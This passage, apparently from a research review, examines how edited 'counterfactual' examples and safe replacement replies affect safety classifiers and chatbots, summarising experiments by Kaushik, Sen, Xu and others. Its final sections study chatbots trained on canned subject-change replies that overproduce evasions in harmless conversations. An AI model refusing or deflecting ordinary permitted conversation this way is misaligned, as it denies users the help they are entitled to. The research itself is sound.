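Training on word replacements improved accuracy on word replacements and lowered it on every other type of edit, as the theory predicts. Training on insertions reduced accuracy more, with a 14-point drop on negation (though that test had only 80 examples). Training on phrase replacements transferred better, which Joshi and He attribute to phrase replacement being a broad category that covers many smaller changes. But it also gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline on phrase replacements themselves, which the theory doesn't explain.

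The damage from word replacements may have been due to chance in sampling. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment on different subsets of the data, the classifier trained on word replacements beat the baseline on all six tests. The one trained on insertions still did worse than the baseline on four of the five types it hadn't seen, including negation (57.8% against 66.8%).

Mixing in many unedited examples also helped. In another experiment, Joshi and He used 7,000 examples, only 10% of them edits. The classifier trained with insertions then matched the baseline on negation, at about 77%. They suggest that the unedited examples kept the model from overfitting to one type of edit. The unedited turns preserved harmful agreement in the second three-feature dataset in the same way.

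Results from a separate task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, fit this explanation. In that task, 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five types tested, by between 1.7 and 11.8 points. Training on edits that only changed a negation lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases, but by less than 3 points.

Joshi and He also tested the value of variety by adding one type of edit at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on an out-of-domain inference test rose with the number of edit types. Collecting more edits was less useful, and beyond about 2,000 examples the edited data did worse out of domain than the same amount of ordinary data, presumably because editors kept making the same kinds of change.

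The benefit also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% out of domain when trained on the edited inference data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data. RoBERTa, whose initial training used much more text, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without. However, Fan and colleagues found that edited data generally beat an equal amount of original data, including for RoBERTa. It is therefore unsettled whether edits are worse than ordinary data for stronger models, and both groups worked with models far smaller than today's.

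Fan and colleagues did find errors of the kind that myopia would cause. One review called a film "predictable" but praised its style and depth. A classifier trained on the original reviews was 99% confident that this was positive, while one trained on edits called it negative, with 52% confidence. The second classifier seems to have given too much weight to the critical word and too little to the "but" after it. Editors had mostly changed words and left sentence structure alone, so structure was one of the untouched robust features. (Fan and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and it doesn't show how common such errors are.)

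### Why a classifier uses the topic at all

In the three-feature example, the classifier relied on the topic because it was indistinguishable from the insult. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a reason why this can happen even when the features do differ. In their model, a hidden common cause z influences both a causal feature x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂, but only x₁ affects the label:

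x₁ = bz + u₁

x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u_y

The u terms are independent random variation, and all the variables are normally distributed. In safety data, z might be the forum a turn came from, x₁ its hostility and x₂ its topic. If the classifier measures hostility perfectly, least squares gives hostility a weight of a and topic a weight of 0, since topic adds nothing once hostility is known.

If hostility is measured with noise, the topic becomes a useful clue to the turn's true hostility. With a, b, c and every variance set to 1, including the variance of the measurement noise, the weights are 0.6 for hostility and 0.2 for topic. As the noise grows without limit, the hostility weight approaches 0 and the topic weight approaches 0.5. Written text has no literal measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a model trained on limited data represents meaning imperfectly, and that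 this has a similar effect.

Editing solves the problem by setting x₁ independently of z. Each topic then appears in both a hostile and a harmless turn, so the topic doesn't predict the label, however noisy the measurement of hostility. Kaushik and colleagues also consider the reverse case, where the label produces the text, as when a writer's hostility shapes the wording. The classifier then gives the topic some weight even without measurement noise, and the editor has to write what the same person would have said in a different mood. Joshi and He's model also assumes that the label produces the text.

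To test the account, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training texts with random ones. If editors had changed the causal words, scrambling those words should hurt a classifier badly out of domain. Scrambling the rest should do less harm there, and might even help. They trained classifiers on film reviews and tested them on more film reviews and on Yelp reviews of businesses. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after scrambling all the words in question:

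| Classifier | Edited words scrambled: films | Edited words scrambled: Yelp | Other words scrambled: films | Other words scrambled: Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The support vector machine, a simpler classifier that ignores word order, behaved as predicted. BERT matched the prediction less closely. On Yelp, scrambling the unedited words lowered its score by 13.6 points, though scrambling the edited words hurt it much more, even though there were fewer of them. The 13.6-point loss could mean that BERT needs intelligible sentences around the important words, or that the unedited words contained robust features, as the theory of incomplete edits would suggest.

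The pattern disappeared when Kaushik and colleagues let a model choose the important words, using its attention or the sensitivity of its output to each word. Editing methods that search for the words behind a classifier's decision may have the same problem, although Bhan and colleagues measured importance differently. Automatic rewriting also did poorly. BERT scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews after training on human edits and 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited reviews. With edits from four automatic systems that reversed the sentiment, it scored between 61.8% and 78.4%. Those systems date from 2017 to 2020, so the result may not hold for rewrites by current language models.

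### Which assumptions fail

Both analyses take the features as given, and training only decides how to weight them. Large pretrained models start with features they have already learned, which differ from model to model. *CoBA* (2025), which presents a method for generating varied counterfactual text, analyzes which words matter to different model architectures and finds that the spurious correlations vary considerably between them. Pretraining could make incomplete edits less harmful. If a model already represents insults and harmful agreement as two forms of ill will, edits to insults might improve its detection of both. Pretraining could also make edits less necessary, as RoBERTa's results suggest, but the linear theory can't show whether either effect occurs.

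The assumption that an edit changes only a turn's safety is also doubtful when a language model writes the edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) concerns reward models, which score chatbot answers during training, and acknowledges that rewriting an answer to change one quality may also change irrelevant ones. To counter this, it adds pairs of equally good answers, labelled as ties, so that the model learns to ignore the irrelevant differences. Training data for a safety classifier could similarly include edits that change an unsafe turn's wording but leave it unsafe.

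Another problem is that adding up separate features describes language poorly. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should reveal the label in a task that requires understanding, because even "amazing" can be sarcastic or negated. Fan and colleagues admit that their theory leaves out interactions between features.

Whether a reply is safe in context can depend entirely on the interaction between the reply and the user's claim, as with the reply "I think so". Let the claim be +1 if it is racist and −1 if it is decent, and let the reply be +1 if it agrees and −1 if it disagrees. The label is the product of these two features, with +1 meaning unsafe. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature predicts the label on its own, and the best linear classifier gives both a weight of 0. Training only on edited replies to racist claims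 would instead put the full weight on agreement, so the classifier would label agreement unsafe whatever the claim.

Sexism data contains a milder version of the same problem. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) includes a pair in which "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport". The edited sentence is correctly labeled non-sexist, because the original was sexist only in combining a hostile claim with a female target. But the edit keeps the hostile claim, so a linear classifier would put all its weight on the word "females" and flag friendly remarks about women. About 79% of the sexism edits that Sen and colleagues examined changed a gendered word.

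### Two predictions

If the theory is right, varied edits should work better than uniform ones when the amount of training data is the same. Joshi and He's experiment with added edit types supports this. So does *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), which retrieved naturally written text to guide a language model towards more diverse edits. These edits improved out-of-domain results on natural language inference and sentiment analysis more than other augmentation methods did. There is also some evidence from hate speech detection. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) found that training on edits to identity words produced the most false positives on harmless posts that mention identity groups, and that mixing in other kinds of edit reduced these errors without lowering F1.

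An editor who rewrites more of a turn will change more of its robust features but is also more likely to change the topic or style, which can strengthen a shortcut. The theory therefore predicts that many different small edits will work better than a few large ones.

The second prediction is that training on single-word edits will make a classifier worse at detecting implicit harm, such as polite agreement with a racist claim. The small edits in ParaDetox could have this effect. The effect should be strongest when edits make up much of the training set, when few of the unedited turns are implicitly harmful, or when editors remove a swear word and miss the harm that remains.

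A fair test would add word-level edits to a safety dataset while keeping its size fixed, then measure recall separately on explicit insults and on implicit harm. The theory predicts that recall on implicit harm will fall even if recall on explicit insults rises. A single F1 score for all unsafe turns could hide that drop.

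## Controlled experiments on safety classifiers

Adding edited copies to a training set changes both its size and its content, and either change could improve a classifier. Controlled experiments separate the two effects by comparing training sets of equal size that differ only in where the examples came from. Researchers have run them mostly on film reviews, pairs of sentences and social media posts. Only the posts contain harmful language, and none of these texts are conversations, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

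### Edited film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues made this comparison in the 2019 paper that introduced counterfactually augmented data. They took 2,500 film reviews, half of them positive, and paid crowdworkers 65 cents per review to reverse the opinion without making unnecessary changes. Some workers put the praise in sarcastic quotation marks. Others changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", or raised a score from 3 out of 10 to 8. The researchers inspected every rewrite and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the opinion hadn't changed.

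Two workers edited each review, and they usually changed different words. The places both workers changed made up an average of 42% of all changed places in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. A text can therefore have several minimal edits, and the one in the dataset depends on the editor.

One training set contained about 1,700 reviews and their edited versions, and the other contained 3,400 unedited reviews. These are the accuracies of two of the classifiers:

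| Classifier | Training data | Unedited film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Support vector machine | Unedited | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |
| BERT | Unedited | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

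Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on three outside sources, and training on the half-edited data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The edits lowered each classifier's score on ordinary film reviews by less than two points and raised it on the outside sources by 2.4 to 5.8 points.

When trained without edited reviews, the support vector machine did little better than chance on them. It had learned to associate "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors had no reason to change these words, so adding edited reviews to the training data broke the associations, as the theory predicts.

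The small loss on ordinary reviews may come from training on fewer of them. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,700 edits to 19,000 unedited reviews instead of replacing any, BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 93.2%, and its accuracy on edited ones rose from 88.3% to 93.9%. A developer who already has a large safety dataset would also be adding edits to it, but Kaushik and colleagues give no out-of-domain scores for this setup.

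Workers edited the film reviews in both directions, from positive to negative and the reverse, so knowing that a review was edited didn't reveal its label. This matters because the editing left traces, and BERT could tell edited reviews from unedited ones 77.3% of the time. Safety data usually lacks this advantage because researchers mostly edit unsafe turns into safe ones, so any trace of editing points to the label "safe".

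### Edits compared with new examples

The benefit disappeared in a comparison of equal-sized training sets for the inference task, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three datasets: 1,700 unedited sentence pairs, the same pairs plus Kaushik and colleagues' edited copies (8,300 pairs in total), and 8,300 unedited pairs. They then tested the classifiers on 20,000 pairs from a wider range of sources.

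Adding 6,600 edited examples to the training data improved the classifier, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary examples did.

One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. The classifier trained with edits did worse on this test than the one trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing association between negation and contradiction. This is plausible because the editors often added or removed negations.

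Huang and colleagues also counted the distinct four-word sequences in each dataset. The original pairs had 21,500, the pairs plus their edits had 42,500, and the unedited set of the same size had 60,200. An edited copy repeats most of its original, so it gives the classifier less new language than a fresh example does. They conclude that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect edits for training, though they still recommend using edits in tests.

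This argument is weaker for safety data, where safe turns that closely resemble unsafe ones are scarce. A fair comparison would be between a safe edit and an unedited safe turn on an equally sensitive subject, which could easily cost more than the edit.

The two results also come from different models and tasks. Joshi and He's experiments suggest that RoBERTa has less to gain from edited inference data than BERT does. The task probably matters too. A few words usually express the opinion in a film review, and an editor can change them directly, but inference depends on how two sentences relate. Detecting an insult is more like judging a review, while deciding whether "I think so" is a safe reply is more like inference. If that comparison is right, edits should help more with detecting insults than with detecting harm that depends on context.

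### Sexist and hateful posts

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative experiment for safety work, which compared edits from four sources on two kinds of harmful language. The sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist texts, and the hate speech data had 6,503 hateful and 5,759 harmless ones. The texts are single messages, such as tweets, without surrounding conversation.

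People had already edited both collections for earlier projects, and Sen and colleagues had three programs edit the same texts. Polyjuice, built on GPT-2, makes general-purpose changes such as adding a negation or swapping a word, without aiming at any particular label. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model, instructions similar to those the human editors had received. The instructions asked for as few changes as possible and included an example of an edit that changed too much.

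Sen and colleagues trained one classifier on the original texts alone, one for each editor on the originals plus that editor's edits, and one on the originals plus a random mixture of all the edits. All the training sets for a task were the same size, with equal numbers of each label. Edits made up half of the augmented hate speech sets but only a quarter of the augmented sexism sets, because people had turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones and never the reverse. In those sexism sets, half of the non-sexist examples were therefore edits and none of the sexist ones were, as is usually the case in a dataset of safe edits.

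They trained each classifier five times and tested it on texts from its own source, on three or four outside collections, and on HateCheck, a set of difficult cases for hate speech detectors. The tests included 31,724 texts for sexism and 70,767 for hate speech. The main measure was macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels. RoBERTa made the best classifiers, and these are its results:

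| Training data | Outside tests: sexism | Outside tests: hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Originals and human edits | Better than originals alone | Best |
| Originals and ChatGPT edits | Better than originals alone | Better than originals alone, but clearly behind human edits |
| Originals and mixed edits | Best | Better than originals alone |
| Originals and Flan-T5 or Polyjuice edits | Poor | Poor |

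On texts from the training source, the classifier trained on human edits did worse than the one trained on originals alone. Sen and colleagues had already found such a loss in their 2021 study of sentiment, sexism and hate speech. The loss is unsurprising because the source's test set contains no edits, so shortcuts that edits discourage can still help a classifier there. The edits also replaced ordinary examples, as in the film experiment.

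A developer who tested only on data from the usual source would conclude that the edits had made the classifier worse. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the texts the classifier processes in use differ from its training data. For a public chatbot, they probably differ a lot.

Sen and colleagues tested the main differences by comparing which texts each pair of classifiers got right. The differences were statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was between the mixture and ChatGPT's edits in one sexism run. But with tens of thousands of test texts, even a very small difference would be significant, so these results don't show that the gains were large.

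ChatGPT also did well at labelling the test texts itself after seeing a few examples, often beating the trained classifiers. Sen and colleagues warn that the older test sets may have been in its training data. Its score dropped sharply on a sexism dataset released after ChatGPT's launch.

### Edits that left the harm in place

To find out why the automatic edits did worse, two of the researchers labelled 600 of them by hand, 100 per program and task, without looking at the originals. They found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits were failed label flips, leaving them with the wrong label. ChatGPT failed least often, in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. Flan-T5 and Polyjuice together must therefore have failed in about 79% of their sexism edits and 84% of their hate speech edits.

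Flan-T5 changed "Women are more gentle than men" to "Women are less gentle than men". The new sentence is just as much a stereotype, but it went into the training data labeled as non-sexist.

It might seem that Flan-T5 simply changed too little, but the size of the edits doesn't support that:

| Editor | Words changed: sexism | Words changed: hate speech | Similarity in meaning: sexism | Similarity in meaning: hate speech |
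|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

In the sexism data, people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 but altered the meaning more, because they chose the right words. For hate speech they needed almost three times as many changes, perhaps because hatred is more often spread throughout the message. A fixed limit on the number of changed words would therefore suit some harms and not others.

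Sen and colleagues also measured how much each edit helped a classifier predict its assigned label. The measure is called pointwise V-information:

PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

With equal numbers of each label, a classifier given no text assigns each label a probability of ½, so the second term is −1. A PVI near 1 then means the text makes the label almost certain, and a PVI of 0 means the text doesn't help. A negative PVI means the text points to the other label, which often indicates a labelling mistake. The "less gentle" sentence scored −1.8, so the classifier gave its "non-sexist" label a probability of only about 14%.

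Sorting edits by this score also showed that some refusals had been labelled as hate speech. ChatGPT sometimes refused to write a hateful version of a harmless text, and Sen and colleagues removed the refusals by searching for the phrase "As a language model". This missed refusals that were worded differently, which kept the hateful label intended for the edit. Of the five hate speech edits with the lowest scores, four were polite explanations of why ChatGPT would not write hate speech. A guard model trained on enough of these might learn to flag a chatbot for refusing.

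However, a high score does not guarantee a correct label. ChatGPT wrote all five of the highest-scoring hate speech edits, and all five contained the word "filthy". Four insulted people by nationality or religion. The fifth called the coronavirus "a filthy disease", which is not hate speech, but the classifier labeled it as hate speech with equal confidence. It had apparently learned to treat "filthy" as a sign of hate speech. The score can help find wrong labels that contradict the classifier's predictions, but it will miss those that match a shortcut the classifier has learned.

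Sen and colleagues then examined which features of an edit were associated with its score. Flan-T5's and Polyjuice's edits scored about 0.3 lower than human ones in the sexism data and about 0.1 lower for hate speech, after controlling for the size and type of edit. Scores were 0.14 higher for edits that deleted a gendered word and 0.25 lower for edits that added one. Sen and colleagues suggest that deletion makes the text clearly unrelated to sexism and so easy to label, while adding a gendered word often leaves the sexism in place. But deleting these words can also teach the classifier to flag harmless mentions of women.

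ChatGPT's hate speech edits scored slightly higher than people's, but the classifier trained on them was weaker. Sen and colleagues think ChatGPT's edits may have been too easy. Human edits had middling scores, and earlier research had linked such ambiguous examples with better performance on unfamiliar data.

The comparison between human and automatic edits is not quite even. The researchers who collected the human edits checked them and removed the invalid ones. Sen and colleagues reasonably chose not to check the automatic edits, since automation is meant to save labour. The human edits were therefore better partly because the invalid ones had been removed. Sen and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's edits after the same checking.

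Such a run might well narrow the gap. ChatGPT's edits came closer to human edits for sexism, where 14% failed, than for hate speech, where 42% failed. Two tasks are limited evidence, and the 42% also includes edits that required ChatGPT to add hatred, which it may have refused to do. Its failure rate at making hateful text safe could be lower.

*Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* points out that human edits can fail too, since minimal edits of hate speech sometimes keep offensive content. It proposes prompting language models for inclusive rewrites instead, and reports that hate speech detectors trained on these rewrites can outperform those trained on human edits, the opposite of Sen and colleagues' ranking. Either way, someone has to check that an edited text is safe before labeling it safe and adding it to the training data.

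### How close should a safe version be?

If small edits often fail, larger ones might work better. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue for "loose counterfactuals", which keep a text's subject but can change most of its wording. In one example, the writer of a positive game review had to rent a Dreamcast console to play, but "can't wait to buy it for PS2". A program that swaps words for their opposites changed the opening "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive even though its new label was negative. Howard and colleagues' program kept the opening and changed the ending to "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

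The program first picks out the things that the review is about, such as the console, using a database of everyday concepts. It then has a version of GPT-2, trained only on text with the opposite sentiment, write a new review that mentions them. It looks for the text y that maximises

p(y | x) − λ Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

where x is the part of the original that it keeps as an opening, p is the language model's probability, and Cⱼ is 1 if concept j appears in the new text and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ is large, so leaving out a concept costs more than the model could gain by writing something more natural. In one version x is only the first word. In the other it is the longest opening that a separate classifier rates as neutral, which keeps the result closer to the original.

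Howard and colleagues added these texts to sentence-level film reviews and trained RoBERTa on the result. In every test, this classifier matched or beat those trained on two sets of small automatic edits. It also beat a classifier trained on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits in most out-of-domain tests, but did worse than that classifier when the test texts were themselves human edits. One film-review test deserves less weight because the GPT-2 models that generated the new texts had already been trained on its sentences. The Amazon, Twitter and Yelp tests don't have this overlap.

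The small automatic edits in this comparison, like the "Fortunately" one, often failed to change the label. The loose versions may therefore have worked better because more of their labels were correct, not because looser text is better to learn from. Howard and colleagues found that similarity still mattered and that the added examples should stay moderately close to the originals.

The experiments in *CORE*, by Dixit and colleagues, help to separate these explanations because they include texts at several distances from the original. *CORE* first trains a search engine on Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews to place each review near its edited version and away from its paraphrases. A search through about 8 million sentences from reviews then returns text on a similar subject with the opposite opinion. GPT-3 is given four worked examples and edits the original using words from the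 search results. In one case, the search found the phrase "one spectacular production", and GPT-3 replaced "lamentable" with "spectacular" in the review's phrase "lamentable 5 minutes of Arnie". Without the search results, it used "wonderful".

Dixit and colleagues added each kind of text to the same film reviews, and based the additions on about 7% of those reviews. The last two columns give results on two test sets of edited film reviews, one edited by experts and the other by crowdworkers.

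| Added to the training data | Tweets | Film-review sentences | Yelp | Expert edits | Crowdworker edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Search results, unedited | 74.1% | 88.3% | 91.2% | 79.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-3 edits | 75.9% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| GPT-3 edits using search results | 78.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| Human edits | 75.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% | 86.7% | 88.5% |

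The search results are ordinary sentences that resemble the original only loosely. They helped on two of the three outside sources about as much as human edits did, but they lowered accuracy on both sets of edited reviews. Human edits had the opposite strength. They did no better than GPT-3's edits on the outside sources, but they gave the best results on edited reviews by about two points. (Some of that lead on the crowdworker test may come from matching editing styles, but experts wrote the other test.)

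For sentiment, training on varied text prepares a classifier for unfamiliar sources, while training on close pairs teaches it to tell similar texts apart. A safety classifier needs to do both. The edited-review columns, which favour close edits by careful people, are more relevant when the classifier has to allow "You are too impulsive" but block "You are a fool". Variety matters more if the main worry is users who write nothing like the training data.

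Both experiments date from 2022 and used models far weaker than today's. Current models tend to change too much of the text, as El-Haj's Arabic rewrites showed. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (2024) found the same tendency in several language models on three tasks. A developer is therefore likely to get loose safe versions by default, while close ones take more effort.

### Changing the reply or the context

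No published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, seems to have measured what edited chatbot replies contribute to a safety classifier when the size of the training set is kept fixed. SafeConv contains safe alternatives that could be used for such an experiment, but Zhang and colleagues did not train their checker on them.

The closest substitute is Kaushik and colleagues' inference data, because it also consists of two texts whose relationship decides the label. The first sentence can stand for the context and the second for the reply. Workers edited one of them at a time and left the other alone. BERT's accuracy shows that it matters which one they edited:

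| Training data | Unedited pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 unedited pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 unedited pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |
| 3,300 pairs, second sentence edited | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 3,300 pairs, first sentence edited | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, unedited and both kinds of edit | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

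The classifier trained on half a million unedited pairs was still right barely more than half the time when the first sentence had been edited. Training on edits to the second sentence hardly improved this accuracy. Training on edits to the first sentence did, but those edits alone lowered accuracy elsewhere. Only the mixture did reasonably well on all three tests.

Kaushik and colleagues found the likely cause by training a simpler classifier that saw only the second sentence. It should have done no better than guessing, which is about 35% accurate. With 8,300 unedited pairs it reached 60.2%, so many of the labels could be predicted from the second sentence alone. With the same number of pairs from the mixture, its accuracy fell to 44.0%. In the mixture, the same second sentence appears with different first sentences and different labels, so a classifier that ignores the first sentence sees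 conflicting labels for the same text.

A safe version of a chatbot's reply changes only the second text. If the same pattern holds for dialogue, training on such edits will make a classifier more sensitive to the wording of replies but may not teach it to use the context. Teaching it to use the context would take pairs in which the reply stays the same and the user's turn changes, such as "I think so" after a racist claim and after a decent one. These pairs would be useless for a reply such as "You are a fool", which is an insult after almost any message, and labelling the second copy safe would add another failed label flip.

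## Experiments that train chatbots on safe replacement replies

A generator learns to reply to each context as its training data does. One way to make it safer is to keep the contexts that drew unsafe replies but replace each unsafe reply with a safe one. Standard training then makes the safe reply more likely. Other methods also train on the unsafe reply, as an example of what to avoid. Depending on its source, the replacement may keep nothing of the original reply or everything except an insult.

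### Canned replies

Baked-in safety, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the whole recorded reply with a canned one if a safety classifier flags either that reply or the last message in the context. The chatbot then trains on the canned reply. In one example, a user writes "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" and the new reply is a suggestion to talk about Party City, a chain of party shops. The finished chatbot runs without a classifier because the classifier's judgements have already shaped its training data.

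The rule also removes some good replies. If someone in the training data answered an abusive message patiently, the classifier flags the abuse, and the chatbot learns to change the subject instead.

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on small models with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they trained from scratch on Reddit conversations. They gave half of the flagged examples a canned change of subject and deleted the other half to limit the share of canned replies in training. A toxicity classifier then judged the models' replies to Reddit messages. To measure quality, they calculated an F1 score for the overlap in wording between a model's reply and a person's reply to the same small talk. This score doesn't measure how well a model detects unsafe turns.

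| Training | Replies flagged on Reddit | Word overlap in small talk |
|---|---|---|
| All Reddit examples | 15.9% | 0.153 |
| Flagged examples deleted | 5.8% | 0.154 |
| Canned replies | 0.05% | 0.072 |
| Flagged examples deleted, then small talk | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Canned replies, then small talk | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Canned replies, then small talk with many canned replies mixed in | 0.2% | 0.186 |

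The model trained on canned replies was almost never toxic, but it changed the subject so often that its overlap with human replies halved. Further training on small talk fixed this problem but undid most of the safety gain, leaving the model less safe than the one trained with flagged examples deleted. It became safe again only when the later training also included canned replies. Developers who train a model to be safe early on therefore can't assume it will stay safe after further training.

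The main experiments used the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Three people judged each chatbot's replies in 180 conversations that crowdworkers had steered towards unsafe topics. Other crowdworkers compared two chatbots' ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

| Chatbot | Canned replies on Reddit | Canned replies in small talk | Safe when provoked | Preferred to the original |
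|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 55.0% | – |
| Further training, fixed sentence | 50.4% | 1.2% | – | 40% |
| Further training, change of subject | 66.1% | 0.2% | 75.6% | 46% |
| Trained from scratch, change of subject | 97.2% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 45% |
| Original with a separate classifier | – | – | 87.2% | 45% |

Training chatbots on safe replacement replies ("baked-in" safety) helped, but less than leaving the chatbot unchanged and screening its conversations with the same kind of classifier. Only the fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", made a chatbot significantly less popular. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the subject is more engaging because it can start a new conversation.

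The popularity test provides little evidence about how people react when a chatbot changes the subject, because the two chatbots trained to do this practically never did so in the test's ordinary conversations. The test does show that the training left normal chat intact.

The chatbots gave too many canned replies on Reddit. The classifier had flagged about 30% of the Reddit training examples, but the chatbot trained from scratch gave a canned reply to 97% of Reddit messages. It was also less safe under provocation than the chatbot that used canned replies less often. One explanation, which Xu and colleagues did not test, is that it had partly learned to give canned replies based on whether a message came from Reddit. It had seen canned replies in the Reddit data and then trained on ordinary small talk, which the crowdworkers' provocations resemble in style.

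Canned replies also have an advantage in probability. If a fifth of the training examples end in the same sentence, a model that ignored the context would give that sentence a probability of 0.2. An ordinary 20-word reply would have a probability of 0.3²⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion, even if the model gave each word a probability of 0.3. Xu and colleagues' chatbots searched for the most probable reply, so they would choose the canned sentence in every conversation unless they had learned to give it an extremely low probability in safe ones.

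Developers can adjust how often a chatbot gives canned replies by changing the weight of those examples in training. As Xu and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 1.5, the share of replies on Reddit that changed the subject rose from 0.2% to 66.1%, and the share that the toxicity classifier flagged fell from 7.5% to 0.9%. Word overlap in small talk barely changed. Because the evasive replies appear in heated conversations, a developer who checked quality only in small talk would conclude that the extra safety had no downside.

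### Teaching a chatbot when a canned reply is wrong

Overproduction became the main problem in a later study by much the same team, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The study used conversations from the public website of BlenderBot 3, where adults in the United States could talk to the chatbot and rate its replies. The site collected more than 353,000 conversations, and about 30% of the participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages.

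The experiments used a version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues first trained it on feedback, using a reward model, which here is a classifier that predicts whether people would rate a reply as good. They then found unsafe chatbot replies with a safety classifier and added the same contexts to the training data with safe replies, in three ways:

- One chatbot learned a single canned reply, which called the subject sensitive and asked to talk about something else.
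- Another learned varied canned replies. A program picked out a name or thing from the last message and put it into one of several templates, such as "Talking about [Texas] in this context seems to be a sensitive subject".
- The last also learned when these replies were wrong. Its training paired canned replies with safe conversations and made the replies less likely there.

Xu and colleagues used the Cringe loss to lower the probability of unwanted replies. This training objective compares each word of an unwanted reply with a word to which the model already assigns a high probability, and trains the model to make the second word more likely than the first.

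The table gives the share of replies that the reward model rated good, their overlap with expert-written replies, and the share that the safety classifier passed. Level 0 contexts come from conversations with no flagged messages, and level 3 contexts come from conversations where at least 5% of messages were flagged.

| Training | Rated good | Overlap | Safe, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
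|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 16.5 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Feedback | 90.4% | 17.5 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Feedback, one canned reply | 39.7% | 13.8 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Feedback, varied canned replies | 87.7% | 15.6 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Feedback, varied canned replies marked wrong in safe conversations | 90.4% | 17.2 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

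Training on feedback alone improved the chatbot's replies but made them no safer in hostile conversations. Training on a single canned reply made the chatbot look almost perfectly safe but ruined its ability to hold a conversation. Varying the canned reply restored most of that ability, and adding examples of when not to use it restored nearly all the rest.

This fits the arithmetic above, since several templates divide the probability that would otherwise go to one sentence, and the negative examples reduce it directly in safe conversations. The negative examples also make the model use the context, because the same kind of reply is right after an unsafe message and wrong after a harmless one, and the model can't tell which applies from the reply's wording alone. Kaushik and colleagues' inference classifiers improved for a similar reason when the same second sentence appeared with different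 first sentences and different labels.

The safety figures are less reliable than the quality figures. The classifier that judged the replies had also selected the training examples, and it rates almost any canned reply as safe. A chatbot that asked to change the subject every time would score close to 100%. The reward model also influenced the training, but the overlap with expert replies is a more independent measure of quality and shows the same fall and recovery. Xu and colleagues inferred the overproduction of canned replies from these falls in quality and did not report how often each chatbot gave one.

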